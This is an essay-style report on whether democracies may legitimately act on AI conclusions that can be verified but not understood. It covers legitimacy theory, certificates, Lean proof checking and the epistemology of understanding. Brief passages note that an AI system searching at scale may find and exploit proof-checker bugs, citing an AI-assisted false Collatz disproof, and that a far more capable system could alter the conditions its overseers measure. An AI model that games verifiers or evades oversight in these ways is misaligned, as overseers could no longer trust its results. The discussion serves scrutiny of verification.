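# Verified but not understood: AI conclusions and the legitimacy of democratic decisions

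## The question and the distinctions it needs

Every state makes rules that bind people who did not ask for them, and political philosophers have long disputed what entitles it to do so. In a democracy, part of the usual answer is that officials explain why they chose a rule, and citizens can examine the explanation, dispute it and vote the officials out. AI strains this practice because some systems now produce conclusions that people can verify, although not even specialists can explain why they are correct. May a democracy act on such a conclusion?

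In a hypothetical case, a country has four hundred local radio transmitters and thirty channels, and transmitters that stand close together interfere if they share a channel. The regulator asks an AI system whether any assignment of channels avoids all interference. The system answers no and gives a proof of several million small logical steps. It also returns an assignment that works for all but one transmitter. Anyone can download a short program that checks each step of the proof. Universities, the opposition and the broadcasters all run it and find the proof sound. But no engineer can find an ordinary reason in the proof, such as that thirty-one transmitters around the capital stand so close together that each needs its own channel. The regulator orders the remaining station off the air, and its owner must obey or face prosecution. Has the government wronged her, or her fellow citizens?

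Arendt (1967), in *Truth and Politics*, began from the commonplace that truth and politics are "on rather bad terms with each other" and immediately turned to the subject of lying. The radio case involves no lying, and the regulator has published everything it has, but the difficulty remains.

### Correct, confirmed, understood, authorised

The regulator's conclusion is correct if no interference-free assignment exists, and in that sense it was correct before anyone built the AI system. People verify it when they confirm it by a test that does not require them to know why it holds. They understand it when they grasp why it holds, well enough to explain it and to say what would change if the facts changed (for example, whether adding a thirty-first channel or moving one mast would make room for everybody). A body has the right to act on the conclusion when it may rightfully bind others by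 doing so.

Understanding a question, having the authority to decide it and deciding it correctly are different things, though they are easily confused. An engineer might understand radio interference perfectly and still have no right to switch off someone else's transmitter. A regulator acting within its powers might close a station because of an arithmetical error, and the order would be binding until someone overturned it.

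Philosophers call a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not, or cannot, know and follow the steps that matter in it. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, traces the opacity of computational systems to secrecy, to the number of their parts, and to the inscrutability of models that learn patterns too intricate for human analysts. Only secrecy has an obvious remedy, and the radio case assumes that nothing is secret. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, distinguishes reasoning that people cannot follow because they lack the interpretive tools from reasoning that would exceed human minds even if they had full access to it. He counts only the second as a structural failure of legitimacy. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, since someone may yet find a short explanation of reasoning that seems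 beyond human minds.

### Legitimacy as a right to decide

The question of legitimacy, as Bagg and Knight put it in *Legitimacy* (2014), is why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do. In this report, legitimacy means a body's right to make binding decisions. Lazar instead calls that right "authority" and uses "legitimacy" for the exercise of power within its proper limits.

Writers on AI often use "legitimacy" in yet another sense. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt 2024) examines the literature on automated decision systems, the software that makes or helps to make decisions about people in fields such as bail, welfare and hiring. Following Lazar, it separates three questions about power: who may exercise it, how, and for what ends. Legitimacy concerns the "who". In the paper's example, you have a friend who spends impulsively and invests badly.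 You have an excellent record as an investor, care about your friend, and would manage the money scrupulously. You would make better decisions than your friend, but you have no right to make them.

Accuracy, efficiency and fairness all describe how someone uses power. A private telecoms company might run a perfectly fair lottery to choose which radio station must close, but the lottery's fairness would not entitle the company to make that decision. Expertise would not entitle it to do so either. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that some writers confuse using power well with being entitled to it. One of their examples is a 2020 article by Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron, who argued that automation undermines government agencies because it erodes the expertise and efficiency that justify delegating power to them. The criticism is a little harsh in places. Wang and colleagues, whom they also criticise,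 treat accuracy, efficiency and fairness as necessary for legitimacy but do not claim that they are sufficient, as Stone and Mittelstadt acknowledge.

Public acceptance is even easier to mistake for legitimacy, because many social scientists call it legitimacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) traces this usage to the sociologist Max Weber, for whom a regime is legitimate when its people hold certain beliefs about it. Such beliefs can be wrong. Volkswagen and Enron, as Stone and Mittelstadt point out, were seen as upstanding companies until their misconduct became public, and people are especially slow to reassess systems that have become part of daily life.

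The confusion persists in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026), which argues that opacity is a defect of legitimacy even where outcomes are accurate, because people who cannot see reasons, "or credible substitutes for them", cannot form the beliefs that confer rightful authority. But if beliefs confer authority, a fluent false explanation would work as well as a true one, and the radio regulator could make its decision legitimate by inventing a story about crowded masts. David Beetham took a more defensible middle position, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a power relationship is legitimate when it can be justified in terms of people's beliefs. This is a stricter condition than people believing it is legitimate. Surveys measure perceived legitimacy, which a government has good reason to care about, but they cannot show that it had the right to act.

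The distinction between accuracy and legitimacy defines the two words but leaves open what legitimacy depends on. So it doesn't refute the view that being correct can give someone the right to decide. Some philosophers, including Richard Arneson, do base legitimacy on good results.

### Informing a decision and making it

In the radio case the AI system informs a decision. The regulator already has the power to license transmitters, and it could respond to the system's finding in other ways, perhaps by finding more spectrum or by tolerating some interference in the hills. If the system had switched off the transmitter itself, it would have made the decision. For Stone and Mittelstadt this distinction bears on the "who" question, because a power that already has a legitimate basis doesn't need a second one. A new demand for legitimation arises when the parties to the relationship or the kind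 of power changes. Johannes Himmelreich argued that AI creates no such demand where officials use it inside systems that were already coercive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that coerciveness was never the issue and that the relationship itself is new.

Stone and Mittelstadt's test case is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American judges consult when they decide whether to detain defendants before trial. Judges still sign the orders, but Stone and Mittelstadt argue that the score's maker, Northpointe, gained an influence over detention that had belonged to the state. Lazar adds that a single instruction from the company's chief executive about which idea of fairness to use could affect dozens of jurisdictions. A human signature does not prove much either, since Timcke (2025) warns that people who receive approval requests in rapid succession start to approve them without scrutiny. *Artificial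 intelligence and democratic legitimacy* (Jebari and Hultin Rosenberg, 2022) raises the question of democratic legitimacy even for machine learning that only supports public decisions, and holds that gains in efficiency and accuracy do not answer it.

A better sign that officials are still deciding is that they could depart from the output and would sometimes have grounds to. A judge can reasonably doubt a risk score, but a regulator cannot reasonably doubt a finding that everyone has checked, so her agreement with it is no evidence that she has stopped thinking. She still has discretion over what to do about the finding.

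### What the question takes for granted

All of this assumes that the conclusion has been confirmed, which is not yet possible for most policy questions. The radio case is easy because anyone can write down exactly what counts as an interference-free assignment. Predictions used in bail decisions are harder to check. Lazar observes that when a judge detains a defendant because of a predicted risk, nobody can find out what the defendant would have done if released, and no one could run a randomised trial to settle it.

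Even when results are visible, citizens can judge them only against a credible estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Rost thinks this is feasible for bodies such as central banks and public health authorities. He doubts it would remain feasible for a system far more capable than its overseers, because the system could change the conditions they measure and anticipate the standards they use. The overseers would then need abilities like the system's own just to decide whether those standards were good.

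An AI recommendation on taxes or policing that nobody can explain or confirm poses a more basic problem, because the public has neither a reason to believe it nor a way to check it. Arguments about confirmed conclusions don't support acting on it.

### A confirmed truth needs no further permission

Seeking consent to a fact seems odd, since no vote would make room for the four-hundredth transmitter. If citizens already want clear reception and the finding is right, refusing to act on it until somebody can explain it protects no one and leaves everyone with worse reception. In the usual medical comparison, which Lazar takes from the bioethicist Alex John London, most of us would choose a treatment that demonstrably works better for unknown reasons over one that doctors can explain.

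The best philosophical support comes from Joseph Raz's "normal justification thesis". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, one party normally has authority over another if the other will better comply with the reasons that already apply to him by following the authority's directives than by working things out for himself. Broadcasters, for example, already have reason not to jam one another's signals. If they avoid jamming better by obeying the regulator than by negotiating among themselves, the thesis is satisfied, even if they don't understand the regulator's reasoning. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimate AI governance, provided that the people subject to the authority can assess its record independently. A public test meets that condition for the finding itself, but it shows little about how well the regulator uses findings.

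The standard objection is that knowing best does not give anyone the right to rule. Philosophers call rule by those who know best "epistocracy" (Viehoff, *Authority and Expertise*). In an exchange in Cato Unbound (2006), David Estlund called the mistake behind epistocracy the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" To show that the inference fails, he replaced economists with Catholics. Nobody thinks that showing Catholics are right about the law would be enough to show that they may impose it on everyone else. Estlund holds that expertise justifies authority only when a wide range of reasonable people could accept the claim to expertise. He doubts that any such claim would pass, since a well-educated class may have biases that no one has yet thought to look for. Bryan Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that this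 comes close to a circular defence of democracy, and that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us".

Because the radio finding can be verified, Estlund's worry about hidden bias hardly applies to it. The broadcasters can run the program themselves and need not accept that anyone is wiser than they are. But verification does not answer his other point, made in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, that knowledge of what should be done leaves completely open who is to rule. A proof that four hundred transmitters will not fit, for example, does not settle who may switch one off.

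### Power that cannot be explained to the governed is not rightful

Lazar makes the fullest case for this answer. He imagines a state that uses its power for good ends, but whose citizens cannot determine whether it stays within its limits or has any right to that power. It seems to him almost true by definition that such a state neither stays within its limits nor has a right to its power. He also argues that consent carries doubtful moral weight when the person giving it does not know what she is agreeing to, and that the same is true when a public authorises power whose workings it cannot see. Timcke similarly writes, "Where there is no comprehension, there can be no informed consent."

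Tshilidzi Marwala grants in *Rational Opacity* (United Nations University, 2026) that human institutions have always been opaque too. But people can question a flawed human judgment and, with persistence, overturn it. He concludes that a statistically optimal decision may still be unjust if nobody can explain it, contest it or answer for it.

This view also makes it clearer who is wronged. Lazar argues that if a decision is justified in substance, the person subject to it will often have no valid complaint, but everyone else does, because the community as a whole has the right to determine who exercises power and how. The owner of the radio station might therefore have no valid complaint even though her fellow citizens do.

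Lazar has two replies to the medical comparison. The first is that it would equally excuse a wise and benign dictator, whom people would still have good reason to overthrow. The second is that medicine has trials, doctors whom patients can trust, and interests that patient and doctor share, all of which are often missing when governments use AI. The second reply is weaker here, because the radio case includes the verification that he finds missing elsewhere. He also argues that someone who lives by a horoscope and happens to do well is less self-determining than a person who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. The analogy is imperfect, because a public that has tested a conclusion is not relying on luck, but like the horoscope reader, it cannot say why the choice was right.

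Lazar thinks an explanation is sufficient if it lets a reasonably competent citizen tell that power is in the right hands and within its limits. This requires an account of the rules, the evidence, the chain of authorisation and the robustness of the result, but not of the model's inner workings. The radio regulator can supply nearly all of this, though it cannot explain why the finding is true. Theorists of public justification disagree about whether a state owes its citizens reasons of that kind. Stone and Mittelstadt think legitimacy depends on citizens' equal influence over who holds power and under what constraints, and they would leave technical decisions to experts. A parliament that had openly empowered the regulator to act on checked findings would seem to have met most of their requirements. Lazar's comparison with consent raises the question of whether that parliament, or its voters,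 knew what they were authorising.

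## How a conclusion can be checked without being understood

A parliament that lets a regulator act on checked findings should know what a check establishes. A problem small enough to solve by hand illustrates most of this.

### A plan for two walls

A town wants to protect its homes from flooding. Each kilometre of river wall protects 300 homes, and each kilometre of sea wall protects 500. The river bank has room for only 4 kilometres of wall. The river wall is an earth bank that needs no steel, but a kilometre of sea wall takes 2,000 tonnes, and the town can buy 12,000. A kilometre of river wall costs £3 million, a kilometre of sea wall costs £2 million, and the town has £18 million. If x is the length of river wall in kilometres and y the length of sea wall, the limits are:

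- space: x ≤ 4
- steel: 2y ≤ 12
- money: 3x + 2y ≤ 18

An AI system proposes 2 kilometres of river wall and 6 of sea wall, which would protect 2 × 300 + 6 × 500 = 3,600 homes. A citizen can easily confirm that the plan is possible, because it fits on the river bank and uses exactly 12,000 tonnes of steel and £18 million. But she doesn't yet know whether it is the best plan, and she can't try every alternative because walls can be any length, which makes the number of plans infinite.

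The system therefore also supplies a certificate, which is extra information that makes an answer easy to check. Here the certificate is an instruction to multiply the steel limit by 1.5 and add the money limit:

- 1.5 times the steel limit: 3y ≤ 18
- the money limit: 3x + 2y ≤ 18
- the sum: 3x + 5y ≤ 36

The left side of the last line is the number of homes protected, in hundreds. Every plan that respects the limits therefore protects at most 3,600 homes. The proposed plan protects 3,600, so no other plan within the limits can protect more.

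The citizen relies on the facts that an inequality stays true when both sides are multiplied by a positive number, and that adding two true inequalities gives another true one. She doesn't need to know how the system found the plan or why 1.5 was the right number to try. She doesn't need to trust the system either, because a bad certificate would fail her check. If the system had told her to multiply the steel limit by 2, she would have got 3x + 6y ≤ 42. That is true, but it shows only that no plan protects more than 4,200 homes, and she would have seen that this was too weak to prove the system's claim.

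### When the check itself needs a machine

Mathematicians call this kind of problem linear programming. Any such problem that has a best plan also has a certificate like this one, with one multiplier for each limit. A national system of flood defences might have a million variables instead of two, and checking the certificate would take about a million lines of arithmetic. At a line a minute, a citizen working full time would need more than eight years. Ten thousand volunteers could share the work and finish in an afternoon, but each would have checked only one ten-thousandth of the result and would be trusting strangers for the rest.

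A computer can do the sums in seconds. The citizen must then trust the computer, the checking program and the file of figures that she gives it. This is still much less than trusting the system that found the plan. The checking program only has to multiply, add and compare, so a competent student could write one, and so could the opposition. (It should work in exact fractions, since the programs that search for plans usually round their numbers, and a million small errors can add up.)

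The radio regulator's problem is harder because a transmitter either gets a channel or doesn't. If an interference-free assignment exists, the assignment itself serves as a certificate that anyone can check quickly. But nobody has found a general way to give a short certificate that no such assignment exists. This is why the finding against the last transmitter needed a proof of several million steps.

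### Formal proof

In a formal proof, every step follows a fixed rule that a computer can test. Mathematicians usually write proofs in prose and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in, so checking depends on the readers. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson claimed to have proved the Kepler conjecture, that no way of stacking spheres is denser than the way a greengrocer piles oranges. After four years, a panel of twelve referees said they were 99 per cent sure the proof was correct. Hales then set out to have a computer check it, which took until 2014, as the Spanish technology site Xataka recounts in *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla*.

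Lean is the most widely used program for this today. Leonardo de Moura began it at Microsoft in 2013 as a way to prove that software had no bugs. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls the problem Lean addresses in mathematics a "trust bottleneck". No mathematician can personally verify every result she builds on, so she relies on authors she knows and journals she trusts.

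Lean has two parts. The larger part helps people and AI systems write proofs and translates them into a minimal language. The smaller part, called the kernel, checks the translation. In *Lean*, a set of lecture notes from MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) report that the official kernel has about 8,000 lines of code. They compare a Lean proof to a cryptographer's certificate, in that the search for it can be arbitrarily complicated and unreliable because the kernel examines only the result.

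Lean's kernel treats each statement as a category of objects and a proof of the statement as an object in that category, so it checks a proof by confirming that the object belongs there. LambdaClass' *The hitchhiker's guide to reading Lean 4 theorems* gives 1 + 1 = 2 as a simple example. The kernel computes both sides, gets 2 each time, and accepts the proof. A proof that 3 is odd must supply a whole number k for which 3 = 2k + 1, so it consists of the number 1 and the calculation showing that 3 = 2 × 1 + 1.

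The town's result would be a longer statement: for any x and y, if 2y ≤ 12 and 3x + 2y ≤ 18, then 3x + 5y ≤ 36. In Lean, a proof of an "if … then" statement is a function that takes proofs of the conditions and returns a proof of the conclusion. This function would pass the steel limit, 2y ≤ 12, to a theorem in Lean's library about multiplying inequalities by positive numbers. The kernel would confirm that the theorem had every input it requires, including a proof that 1.5 is positive, and that the result was 3y ≤ 18. It would do the same for the theorem about adding inequalities, then compare the last line with the original statement. The kernel would reject the proof if any of these checks failed, but none of them requires a reason why the steps were worth taking.

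Lean's kernel takes a formal statement and a complete proof, and confirms that the statement follows from Lean's basic axioms and the definitions in the file. Anyone can ask Lean to list the axioms that a proof uses. Three are standard, and a gap in the proof shows up as an extra one. The kernel does not check whether the result matters. As the mathematician Alex Kontorovich told the Simons Foundation, Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35.

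Anyone who relies on a machine-checked proof must still trust a few things. *Validating a Lean Proof*, part of the manual from the Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), the non-profit that develops the language, recommends different checks for honest and malicious authors. It groups AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed with the malicious ones, and for these it recommends a tool called comparator. A person first writes the statement in a separate file that the AI system cannot change. The tool then builds the proof in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly that statement, and runs it through the official kernel, an independent checker, or both. The best-known independent checker is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote from scratch in another programming language. Even then, according to the manual, users must trust Lean's logic, the comparator tool and the isolation, and must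 assume that no bug affects all the checkers at once and that the person wrote the right statement.

### Zero-knowledge proof

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the checker that a claim is true and is designed to teach her nothing else. It therefore offers her less than a Lean proof, from which a reader could in principle learn why the result holds.

Suppose a colour-blind woman holds two balls that look identical to her, and her friend claims that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, either swaps them or doesn't, then brings them out and asks him whether she swapped them. If the balls are the same colour, he can only guess, with an even chance of being right each time, and he would get twenty in a row right about once in a million attempts. After twenty correct answers she can be confident that the balls differ, though she has not learned which is red or what the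 difference looks like to him.

Cryptographers can build a similar exchange for any claim that has an easily checked certificate. The prover commits to a scrambled copy of the certificate, then answers random questions that he could not keep answering correctly without it. A contractor could use this to prove that its secret prices fit within the town's £18 million. Freer and Subramanian describe a system called zkPi that turns Lean theorems into zero-knowledge proofs. With it, a mathematician could show that she had proved a theorem without revealing the proof.

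The prover makes a public claim and holds a secret certificate, and the checker asks random questions. If the prover answers them all correctly, it is very likely that the prover has a valid certificate. The checker must still trust that the prover could not predict the questions, that the scrambling is secure and that the software is sound.

A further difficulty for a democracy is that a film of the game with the balls would convince nobody else, because the two friends could have rehearsed the swaps. With this simple kind of proof, each citizen would have to ask her own questions. Newer versions compute the questions from the proof itself by a fixed public procedure, so anyone can check the result later, but they depend on an additional assumption about that procedure. A government that relied on such a proof would also be withholding reasons that somebody has, whereas in the radio case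 nobody has a plain reason to give.

### A record of successful predictions

Many useful conclusions have neither a certificate nor a proof. For example, nobody can prove on Tuesday that a river will flood on Thursday. But people can test the forecasting system by recording each prediction before the event and comparing it with what happened. Records like this are part of the reason scientists already rely on models they cannot interpret.

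Checking a system's past record is a weaker kind of check, because it shows how often the system has been right but cannot establish that the current forecast is right. Suppose a system has made 300 flood forecasts without a mistake. A system with a 1 per cent error rate would still have about a 5 per cent chance of doing this, since 0.99^300 is roughly 0.05. So even a perfect record of 300 forecasts does not rule out an error rate of 1 per cent, which might be too high for a decision about evacuating a hospital.

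A useful record would also show how many of the floods the system predicted, how many false alarms it raised, and whether it did better than the existing method. The percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure on its own, because if the river floods on three days a year, a sign that always reads "no flood tomorrow" is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

People who judge a system by its record must mostly trust things outside the system. The record must include the failures, and the outcomes must be visible, which they are for floods but not, as Lazar observed, for defendants whom a judge has detained. Future conditions must also resemble past ones. A flood forecast that was excellent for thirty years may fail in the first winter after the town builds its walls, because the walls change how the river behaves.

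### The statement checked and the question asked

The citizen's arithmetic showed that 3x + 5y cannot exceed 36. It did not show that a kilometre of sea wall protects 500 homes. Perhaps the surveyor counted some homes twice, or the sixth kilometre runs past empty fields. The check would still succeed, and the town would have the best plan for a coastline that doesn't exist. (Whether it should want to maximise the number of homes at all is a matter of priorities, on which the check is silent.)

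A specification is the exact statement that a checker tests. In the radio case, it includes a list of which transmitters interfere with which. If the list wrongly includes two masts with a mountain between them, the proof that four hundred transmitters won't fit may be flawless, and the owner may still lose her station unnecessarily. She would do better to examine the list than the proof's millions of steps.

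Errors of this kind can be subtle even in mathematics, where definitions are supposed to be exact. Freer and Subramanian attribute some of them to definitions that describe the wrong object, forgotten conditions, and conventions that hide awkward cases. Lean's library, for example, often gives a function a default value, typically zero, where ordinary mathematics leaves it undefined. Suppose the town asked instead for the plan with the lowest cost per home protected, and its software treated division by zero as zero. An £18 million wall that protected no homes would then have a cost per home of zero, and a checker would correctly confirm that no plan was cheaper by that measure.

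In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) reported that the company had stated its results fully in Lean. The proof runs to hundreds of thousands of lines, and de Moura told the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, in *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, that people had run it through checkers they built themselves and that it passed. The magazine also reports that mathematicians are still debating whether the proof answers the original question. More checkers can't settle that debate, because they would all test the proof against the same Lean statement.

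According to Xataka, in November 2026 the mathematician Kevin Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about any result that someone claims to have verified in Lean. They are whether the statement is the right one, whether the file compiles, whether the file proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a flaw in Lean. Software can compile the file and compare the statements, but people have to judge whether the statement is the right one.

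Checking that a Lean statement matches its prose version is harder for some questions than for others. In an online discussion that Rute (2025) opened, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, Timothy Chow distinguished famous conjectures from the ordinary theorems in a new paper. He wrote that the average referee would find it very hard to make sure the Lean version of an ordinary theorem matches the prose, even with an honest and helpful author. A famous problem has the advantage that many people have already studied its formal statement. When an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis appeared in November 2026, Lean's library already had a one-line definition of the hypothesis that the proof's author had not written.

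Public decisions look much more like Chow's ordinary theorems. A town's flood defences need a specification that nobody has studied before, written by officials under a deadline. Some of the remedies Freer and Subramanian suggest would carry over. Someone other than the authors should read the statement before anyone works on a proof, and the authors should test it on cases where they already know the answer. A town could check, for instance, what its formula gives for a wall that protects nobody. Such tests find mistakes, but even a large number of them can't show that none are left.

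### When the checker is wrong

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a false disproof, produced with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Two of Lean's checkers, the official kernel and a version of nanoda that was a week out of date, accepted the disproof.

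A forum post by skybrian, *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, quotes long passages of De Moura's postmortem. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. This was serious because in Lean's logic, as in ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. A kernel that accepts a proof of a contradiction could also accept a proof that the town's best plan protects ten homes, or a proof that it protects ten million.

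The developers published a repair an hour after the report, adding a check that the kernel had omitted on one part of a certain kind of definition. De Moura describes this as a mistake in the program, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory. Nanoda made that check but had a separate gap, which Jeremy Chen had reported and nanoda's maintainer had fixed a week earlier. The false proof got past both checkers because the copy of nanoda was old. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the note that accompanied the repair, advised anyone who checks possibly dishonest proofs to update nanoda as well.

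Kumar believes it was a coincidence that two unrelated bugs came to light in the same week, though according to the postmortem he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the repair, suggested that the bugs might have surfaced together because models had become strong enough to find them. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) gives this some support, since it records that Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug shortly before with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Breitner's suggestion matters for the argument that untrusted search is safe as long as the checker is sound, because a system that makes millions of attempts to get a proof accepted may find a bug that no human would ever have stumbled on.

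The Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* repeats the usual reassurance that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be present in another. This was true of nanoda, which did not share the official kernel's bug, so the false proof needed a second bug to get past it. De Moura concludes that independent checking still works if users keep every checker up to date. But a third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design. Three checkers that share a design may offer little more protection than one, so a government that counts how many programs have accepted a proof should also ask who wrote them and whether their developers copied from one another's designs.

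Lean is not unusual in having such bugs. The blog Machine Logic, discussing the episode in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, noted that Isabelle users have found them in that proof assistant too. According to the release notes on the July repairs in Lean FRO's *The Lean Language Reference*, some of the kernel's bugs affected even comparator unless the user also ran an outside checker. In its roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027, Lean FRO plans to make outside checking routine for every user, support new independently written kernels, and work with AI research teams that have access to the strongest models.

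The Collatz disproof attracted attention partly because the result would have been sensational if true. A false proof about channel assignments in one country might not attract attention, and the owner of the closed station would have the most reason to look for a flaw. Unlike someone challenging an expert's opinion, she can run the proof file again each time a checker is repaired. That helps her only if the regulator keeps the file public and can reverse the order when the proof fails.

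## What understanding adds to knowing that something is true

The owner of the closed radio station can run the regulator's proof to confirm that the four hundred transmitters do not fit into thirty channels, but however often she runs it, she won't be able to say why. Philosophers who study knowledge disagree about whether people in her position just need more facts or lack something of a different kind.

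### The boy whose house burned down

The philosopher Duncan Pritchard imagines a house that burns down because of faulty wiring. A firefighter tells the owner the cause, and the owner tells his young son. Pritchard thinks the boy knows why the house burned down, because he has learned the truth from someone he is right to trust. But the boy has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

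Adults, too, often know things without understanding them. In *The Key Characteristics of Understanding and the Nature of its Value*, Emma Gordon (2008) describes a friend, a sound engineer, who uses isolating transformers. He knows that 240 volts go in and 240 come out, and that the safe side has a "floating earth", but he admits that he doesn't understand why this is a good thing.

Alison Hills has tried to say exactly what such people are missing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* reports her list of six abilities, all of which a person needs in order to understand why something is so. Applied to the fire, they are the abilities to:

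- follow someone else's explanation of why the house burned down
- explain it in her own words
- conclude, from the fact that the wiring was faulty, that a fire was likely
- draw the right conclusion about a similar case, such as a neighbour's house with a damaged cable
- give faulty wiring as the reason when she hears about the fire
- give the right reason for a similar event, such as a scorched socket at a school

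The boy can say "faulty wiring" when someone asks about his own house, but he can't do much else on the list. Hills allows that people have these abilities to different degrees, and that some cases may require further ones. She doesn't think learning more facts is enough to acquire them, because a person could know many facts about wiring and still lack the judgement to reach the right conclusion about an unfamiliar house.

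A citizen can check the certificate, and so know that the town should build 6 kilometres of sea wall and 2 of river wall, without understanding why. The reason is that £1 million protects 250 homes if spent on sea wall but only 100 if spent on river wall. The town should therefore build sea wall until it runs out of steel, then spend whatever money is left on river wall.

The certificate's multiplier for steel, 1.5, also has a meaning, which is that another 1,000 tonnes of steel would protect a net 1.5 hundred homes. The steel would allow another half a kilometre of sea wall, which would protect 250 more homes, but the £1 million to build it would have to come from the river wall, leaving 100 homes there unprotected. A citizen who understands this can work out new cases for herself. If the town could buy twice as much steel, for example, she would see that it should spend all its money on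 sea wall.

The radio station's owner is worse off than the boy, who at least knows what caused the fire. She knows that the transmitters do not fit, but not why.

### Why philosophers value it

Jonathan Kvanvig thinks understanding is especially valuable because it involves grasping how pieces of information explain and support one another. He allows that someone can understand a subject despite having some false beliefs about it, as long as her central beliefs are true. Catherine Elgin is more permissive. In one of her examples, a seven-year-old believes that humans descended from apes. This is not strictly true, since humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape, but the child understands more than someone who thinks that humans did not evolve. Copernicus was also wrong to think that the Earth moves in a circle around the sun, but his theory was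 still a great advance on Ptolemy's.

Governments nearly always simplify their explanations, so this disagreement has practical consequences. The town might tell residents that sea wall is better value than river wall. This is true at present prices but would be false if sea wall cost more than £5 million a kilometre. Elgin could say that a resident who believed it without qualification had some understanding of the plan. Kvanvig would have to decide whether her mistake was central, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his view leaves open what makes a belief central.

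Pritchard suggests a way around the problem. Scientists know that the ideal gas law describes a gas that doesn't exist, so they use it without believing it is literally true. A town could likewise tell residents that its explanation is simplified, and the price at which it would stop being right.

### The view that understanding is only more knowledge

Stephen Grimm (2006) argues in *Is Understanding A Species Of Knowledge* that understanding is a kind of knowledge and, like knowledge, requires truth. If your refrigerator has stopped working and you find it unplugged, you may feel that you understand what happened. But if a short circuit broke the refrigerator and someone then unplugged it for fear of fire, you only thought you understood.

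Grimm also argues that luck can prevent understanding, just as it can prevent knowledge. Kvanvig had denied this. In his example, someone reads an accurate book about why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America, although she could easily have picked up an inaccurate one. Kvanvig says she understands what the book taught her but doesn't know it, because she was lucky to find the truth. Grimm replies that the answer depends on the source of the luck. If the author made everything up and happened to be right, the reader neither knows nor understands why the Comanche were dominant. If the author was a careful expert and the reader was merely lucky to choose that book, she may well do both.

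This matters for AI because a system can attach a fluent explanation to a conclusion that people have checked. Suppose the regulator's system adds, correctly but with no reliable way of finding it out, that the transmitters don't fit because thirty-one stations around the capital all interfere with one another. On Kvanvig's view, the broadcasters would then understand why the transmitters don't fit. Grimm would deny this, and he seems to be right, because they would have been just as ready to believe a false story about the coast. Checking the conclusion does not check the explanation. In this case somebody could check the explanation too, by looking up 465 pairs of stations in the list of which ones interfere, and the broadcasters would then have a reason they were entitled to believe.

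Kareem Khalifa, in *Understanding, Explanation, and Scientific Knowledge*, treats understanding as a matter of degree. A person's understanding of why something is so improves as she grasps more of the correct explanations and how they fit together. An atmospheric physicist and her first-year student may both understand why the sky is blue, but the physicist understands it much better. How much understanding is enough depends on the situation. Khalifa writes that his understanding of why his car moves is good enough for driving around Vermont, but not for a repair shop. Petri Ylikoski (2019), in a review with the same title, explains that Khalifa thinks understanding requires no abilities beyond those needed to know an explanation.

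If Khalifa is right, a government could bring citizens closer to understanding by giving them more knowledge, including checked answers to questions about what would happen if the facts were different. If Hills is right, a citizen could read many of these answers and still not understand until she could work out the next one herself, so the government would need to teach people as well as publish answers. Khalifa's standard also suggests that voters might need to understand a policy only as well as a driver understands a car, while officials need to understand it as well as a mechanic does.

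But the dispute makes little difference to the radio case, because Khalifa, Grimm and Hills would all agree that the broadcasters don't understand the finding. Khalifa requires knowledge of explanations, and nobody has an explanation of why the transmitters don't fit, though he limits his theory to empirical matters and makes no claims about mathematics. Grimm's later work describes understanding as knowledge of how some things depend on others, which he treats as a kind of ability, so he is closer to Hills than the labels suggest. Since they agree on this case, it is more useful to ask what citizens could do if they understood the finding, and whether they could do the same things with a reliable checker.

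### Noticing when a conclusion no longer applies

In Edge's *Learning By Thinking*, the psychologist Tania Lombrozo argues that explaining past events is crucial to predicting and influencing later ones. For example, suppose the price of sea wall in the flood plan doubles from £2 million to £4 million a kilometre. Someone who understands the plan can work out that £1 million of sea wall would protect 125 homes, so the town should still build sea wall first. At £6 million a kilometre, £1 million would protect only 83 homes, so the town should build the river wall first.

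A person without this understanding can ask the AI system for a new plan and check its certificate. If the problem had a million variables instead of two, this would be far more reliable than anyone's intuition. The radio regulator could have a computer do this each time someone moves a mast.

This works only for changes to things the specification mentions. If the sea begins to flood a street that used to stay dry, the original certificate will still pass its check. Somebody has to notice the water and realise that it matters to the plan. Any resident might notice the water, but she is more likely to realise that it matters if she knows the plan depends on how many homes each kilometre protects.

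### Proposing alternatives

A citizen who understands that a shortage of steel is limiting the town might suggest buying more or designing a sea wall that needs less. A certificate shows only that no better plan exists within the current limits, and the best ideas may be ones that change those limits.

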